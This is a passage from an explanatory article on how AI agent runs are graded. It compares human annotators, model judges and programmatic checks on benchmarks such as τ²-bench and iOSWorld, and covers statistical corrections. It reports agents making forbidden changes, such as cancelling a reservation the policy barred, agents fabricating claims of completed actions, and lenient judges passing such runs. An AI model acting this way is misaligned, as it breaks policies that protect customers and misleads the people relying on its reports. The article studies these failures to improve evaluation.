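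Two experts labelled each run separately and agreed on 89.1% of steps. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.767. The experts then settled their differences by discussion. Once both have marked the same mistake, the carry-forward rule makes many of their later labels match automatically, so the 89.1% doesn't show how often they chose the same first error.

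The annotators could also see official solutions and labels suggested by three models. To check whether the suggestions had swayed them, Fan and colleagues had a separate group relabel 100 runs without the models' labels. This group agreed with the original labels on 84.06% of steps. Fan and colleagues conclude that the suggestions mainly made the work easier, and point out that the final labels matched the three models' suggestions on only 66.9% to 72.1% of steps. The five-point drop in agreement could still mean that the suggestions pulled some annotators toward the same answer.

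People agree much less about where long runs go wrong. In *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026), annotators looked for the earliest decisive error that the agent never repaired, in failed runs averaging 156 steps. Across 310 pairs of independent labels, the two annotators chose the same step in 40.3% of pairs, were within five steps of each other in 50.3%, and were more than 20 steps apart in 38.1%. A disagreement of more than 20 steps about the first error in a 156-step run would change the first-error score by at least 0.13. The comparison isn't exact, because the first-error rule also counts errors that the agent later repairs.

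Some published agreement figures leave out the hard cases. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) reports near-perfect agreement (kappa 0.91) on the critical step in τ²-bench runs. But its data set contains only the 86 runs in which at least two of three annotators had already chosen the same step.

People also misjudge whole runs, where the question is simpler. For *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026), an expert rechecked 30 web runs that earlier annotators had labelled successful and judged 8 to be failures. In one, the agent was asked to find an item pictured with a desktop screenshot but found a mobile screenshot.

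### How models label the same steps

Fan and colleagues gave 20 models the complete runs and the same labelling rules. *Step accuracy* is the share of all steps on which the model's label matches the human one. *First-error accuracy* is the share of runs in which the model and the people put the first −1 at the same step, or both find no error. These are the results for eight of the models, which are now about a year old or older, in per cent:

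| Model judge | Step accuracy | First-error accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, with reasoning | 81.6 | 65.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 78.3 | 55.0 |
| Kimi-K2.5, with reasoning | 75.9 | 62.4 |
| GPT-5.2-Chat | 74.8 | 61.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, with reasoning | 72.8 | 59.6 |
| Qwen3-30B, with reasoning | 68.5 | 52.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 55.9 | 38.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 35.3 | 37.5 |

Even the best judge misidentified the first error in about a third of runs. The two measures also rank judges differently. Without reasoning, Gemini 3 Flash labelled more steps correctly than GPT-5.2-Chat but found fewer first errors, so anyone building a benchmark with the first-error rule should choose a judge by the second column. That column makes weak judges look better than they are, though, because a judge that never reports an error still gets credit for every run without errors.

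On the longest quarter of runs from each test, the judges' step accuracy fell by 4 to 13 percentage points and their first-error accuracy by 11 to 22. More recent methods also struggle with long runs. *DeFA* (2026), which traces dependencies between steps, found the exact failing step in 45.8% of runs with 11 to 32 steps but only 17.2% of runs with 33 to 130. The best method that Zhang and colleagues tried on their longer runs found it in 24.1%.

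Fan and colleagues examined the mistakes of two judges and found that both labelled too many steps correct. The judges had the most trouble with neutral steps, which they often labelled correct. This mistake doesn't affect a first-error score if neutral steps keep their credit, but labelling a wrong step correct does, because credit then continues past the actual first error.

Another experiment tested whether the carry-forward rule helps a judge pick the best of eight attempts at a GAIA question. Using the rule, DeepSeek-V3.2 with reasoning chose a correct attempt for 64.2% of questions, against 50.9% when it judged each step on its own. Gemini 3 Flash also did better with the rule (58.5% against 52.8%), but DeepSeek-V3.2 without reasoning did worse (49.1% against 52.8%). Fan and colleagues suggest that withholding credit after an error helps only if the judge can find errors reliably. The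 evidence is weak because the percentages all fit a set of 53 questions, which would make the differences seven, three and two questions.

### Weak agents that stop early

The human labels also show that step scores can make a weak agent look better than it is. Of the five agents in *AgentProcessBench*, Qwen3-4B completed the fewest tasks but had a relatively high share of correct steps. It tended to give up early on difficult tasks, before making many wrong steps.

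Suppose a task needs ten steps. One agent takes a correct step and then gives a wrong final answer, so half its steps are correct. Another takes four correct steps, makes a mistake and builds on it for five more steps, so only 40% of its steps are correct, although it got further.

Fan and colleagues recommend first-error accuracy for a fairer comparison, but that metric measures how well a judge finds errors, so it can't correct the agents' scores. Dividing by the reference path's length, as Feng and colleagues do, gives these two agents 1/10 and 4/10.

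### Forbidden changes that model judges accept

A model judge can be consistent without being accurate. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) collected 2,160 runs of τ²-bench's airline and retail tasks by two older agents, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini. GPT-4.1-mini also judged every run twice from the transcript, without seeing the expected answer or the company's policy. It gave the same verdict both times in 98.2% of runs but agreed with the benchmark's own scoring in only 56.2%. When the two disagreed, the judge was almost always more lenient. It passed 929 of the 1,007 runs that the benchmark failed, and failed only 17 that the benchmark passed.

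To find out which verdicts were right, Im and a colleague labelled 120 of the runs without seeing any grader's verdict. In 11, the agent had changed the database when it should have refused. In one of these, a customer asked to cancel a reservation that the policy didn't allow him to cancel. The agent cancelled it, the conversation ended politely, and the judge passed the run.

Im compared the judges with a very simple program, which checks only whether the task called for a change to the database and whether a change occurred. The last column shows how often each grader agreed with people about whether the agent had handled the task correctly, weighted to represent all 2,160 runs:

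| Grader | Forbidden changes passed (of 11) | Fully correct runs failed (of 55) | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 10 | 1 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4.1-mini with the policy | 11 | 0 | 0.62 |
| GPT-4.1 | 9 | 4 | 0.62 |
| GPT-4.1 with the policy | 10 | 3 | 0.62 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 11 | 0.74 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with the policy | 0 | 40 | 0.58 |
| Check for database changes | 0 | 2 | 0.77 |
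| τ²-bench's own scoring | 0 | 9 | 0.82 |

The program's result on forbidden changes is perfect by definition, because Im counted a forbidden change only if the task called for no change and one occurred, which is exactly what the program checks for. The more informative result is that most judges passed nearly all of the runs with forbidden changes. Giving the strongest judge the policy made it catch all 11 runs, but it then also failed 40 of the 55 runs in which the agent had done everything right.

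The program misses many wrong decisions because it doesn't check what the change was. People found a wrong decision about changing the database in 53 of the 120 runs, and the program caught 24 of them. In 25 of the 29 it missed, the task called for a change, but the agent made the wrong one or made it at the wrong time. Run A would pass this check, since the task calls for a refund and the agent issued one.

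No grader judged policy compliance well. In the main comparison, the two versions of the GPT-4.1-mini judge, the program and τ²-bench's own scoring all agreed with people less often than a rule that always answers "compliant". The two human annotators also had trouble, reaching a kappa of only 0.306 on this question even after meeting to align their criteria.

In some runs of Im's study, GPT-4.1-mini checked each proposed change before the agent could make it, but it received only the first 800 characters of each recent message. In one run, it rejected a legitimate change to an order five times, repeatedly citing a lack of confirmation that the order was still pending. The confirmation was at character 950 of a tool reply. A step grader with the same limit could mark a correct call as an error and give the agent no credit from that point on.

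### Judging one screenshot at a time

Judging steps separately can also make a grader too generous. *iOSWorld* (Jang, Woodside and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 133 tasks on a simulated iPhone. Each task has a list of criteria, 8.4 on average, such as finding a particular restaurant or sending a message. A model judge, GPT-5.4 Mini, assessed runs in two ways. The whole-run version saw all the screenshots and actions together. The per-step version saw one screenshot at a time, with the agent's action and reasoning, and listed the criteria the agent had now met. A criterion earned credit if the judge listed it at any step.

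Four people graded 128 runs by Claude Opus 4.6, covering 1,094 criteria. They judged that runs met 70% of their criteria on average, compared with 83% for the per-step judge. The per-step judge wrongly credited 188 criteria, and the whole-run judge wrongly credited 79. The per-step judge also agreed less with people about whether the task had succeeded, with a kappa of 0.61 compared with 0.77 for the whole-run judge.

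Jang and colleagues attribute the leniency to the rule that one screenshot is enough to credit a criterion. If the judge wrongly credits a criterion in 1% of screenshots, independently, the chance of doing so at least once in 34 steps is 29%. Under the first-error rule, false rejections accumulate in this way instead. The one-screenshot rule also ignores later damage, so an agent that adds the right item to a basket and then removes it would keep the credit.

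A larger judge, the full GPT-5.4, did no better on the same 128 runs. Its agreement with people had a kappa of 0.51, and it wrongly failed 27 runs and wrongly passed one. Accuracy also varied with the type of criterion. The whole-run judge made no mistakes on the 29 criteria about taps and swipes, but it was wrong on 15% of those about whether the agent had reported the right information.

### When the benchmark's own grader is wrong

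A program gives the same verdict every time it reads the same record, but that verdict may be wrong. The expert audit by Vaghasiya and colleagues, which found 92 wrong verdicts in 496, covered two benchmarks that mainly use programs and two that use model judges:

| Benchmark | How it grades | Runs reviewed | Wrong verdicts | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench retail | Database and message checks | 112 | 11 | 9.8% |
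| MCP-Atlas | Model judge, by claims in the answer | 89 | 12 | 13.5% |
| Berkeley leaderboard | Parsed calls and simulator state | 200 | 40 | 20.0% |
| LiveMCPBench | Model judge | 95 | 29 | 30.5% |

The error rates don't show that either kind of grader is better overall, because the tasks and agents differ. Kimi-K2.6 produced the τ²-bench runs, and MiniMax-M2.7 produced the rest.

Of the 11 wrong verdicts on τ²-bench, eight failed good runs and three passed bad ones. In one of those three, a customer wanted to return two orders, and the agent transferred her to a human without processing either return. The run passed because the database hadn't changed and the test didn't explicitly require the returns. The Berkeley leaderboard sometimes ended a run before the agent could correct an error.

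LiveMCPBench's scores also vary from one run to the next. Vaghasiya and colleagues ran the same agent on the same 95 tasks 23 times, and its score ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%. The standard deviation was 5.4 percentage points, compared with about 4.7 if each task were decided by an independent random draw with the same average pass rate. Some of the variation comes from the agent, which made new attempts each time. But the judge also writes new grading criteria for each task on every run, so it may judge identical work by different standards.

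### Which grader for which decision

Programs are most reliable on facts that the tools record, such as whether a refund went out, for how much and to whom. Mohammadi's program for the simulated refund desk applied eight rules about such facts. It caught every planted fault of four kinds and missed every fault of the other two. It raised no false alarms on 100 faultless runs. An added rule that required the tools in a fixed order caught all 50 faults of one of the missed kinds, but it also flagged 27 of 47 real-agent runs that the original rules had passed. Someone still has to decide whether the order matters when a program finds a step out of order.

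Model judges are more useful when the grader has to interpret text, although their performance depends heavily on the model and its instructions. When Mohammadi prompted a 14-billion-parameter model to check every step, it caught all the faults that left the reply to the customer unchanged and flagged none of the 100 faultless runs. But it missed 41 of 50 invented promises in the reply, such as a claim to have cancelled a subscription that appeared nowhere in the record. An 8-billion-parameter model flagged 397 of 400 runs, including every faultless one. Planted faults may also be easier to find than natural ones. Among a real agent's runs, the 14-billion-parameter model flagged only 6 of the 13 that the program's checks had found faulty.

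People are the best available judges of whether an unusual route was acceptable or what a customer meant, but they are slow and they disagree. Vaghasiya and colleagues' experts needed nearly 11 minutes per task. Benchmark designers can use people's time better by having them write the rules, review disputed cases and label a sample for checking the other graders. Im suggests turning each policy clause into a condition that a program can check, and separately marking the clauses that leave room for interpretation. For a first-error score, the program could then stop credit at a clear violation, and a person could review any other step that a model judge marks as wrong.

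### What to publish about a grader

Accuracy alone is a poor measure of a judge when most steps are correct. *SeekJudge* (2026) introduces a test with about 5,000 labelled steps, of which about 500 are errors. A judge that called every step correct would be about 90% accurate without finding one mistake. *SeekJudge* therefore reports precision (the share of flagged steps that are really wrong) and recall (the share of wrong steps that the judge flags).

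For a first-error score, a benchmark should report how often its grader rejects any step in a faultless run. If the grader's mistakes are independent, it can wrongly reject at most 0.26% of correct calls for a perfect 20-call run to keep full credit 95% of the time. Confirming a rate that low with 95% confidence would take about 1,170 correct calls with no false rejections. *E-valuator* (2025) controls this risk over a whole run by converting a judge's successive scores into a statistical test that flags no more than a chosen share of successful runs.

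Once people have labelled a sample, the benchmark can correct the judge's average. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends estimating the judge's *sensitivity* (the share of correct items it accepts) and *specificity* (the share of wrong items it rejects), and publishing a corrected score with a confidence interval. The correction is:

true share correct = (share accepted + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

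Suppose a judge accepts 95% of correct steps (its sensitivity) and rejects 70% of wrong ones (its specificity). If it accepts 88.5% of an agent's steps, the corrected share of correct steps is (0.885 + 0.70 − 1)/(0.95 + 0.70 − 1) = 0.585/0.65, or 90%. This corrects the plain average but not the first-error score, which depends on where in each run the judge's mistakes fall. Checking the first-error score requires people to label complete runs, so that the benchmark can report how far the judge's scores differ from theirs.

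The sample should include runs by every agent in the comparison, because a judge's accuracy can differ between agents. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) measured judges by sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 0 for a judge no better than chance and 1 for a perfect one. On biology questions, one judge scored 0.09 on answers by Gemma 3 and 0.38 on answers by Qwen 2.5. In one case, applying one model's correction for judge error to both models reversed their true ranking, and the confidence interval seemed to support the wrong result.

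A model judge's accuracy can also depend on which agent it is judging. In *RideWay* (2026), a panel of model judges agreed with people on all 30 runs by the stronger agents but disagreed on seven of the 45 runs by weaker ones. Jang and colleagues' whole-run judge had a kappa of 0.77 on runs by Claude Opus 4.6 but only 0.49 on a smaller set by Gemini 3 Flash. Checking a benchmark's judge only on the best agent's runs may therefore miss larger errors in the other agents' scores.
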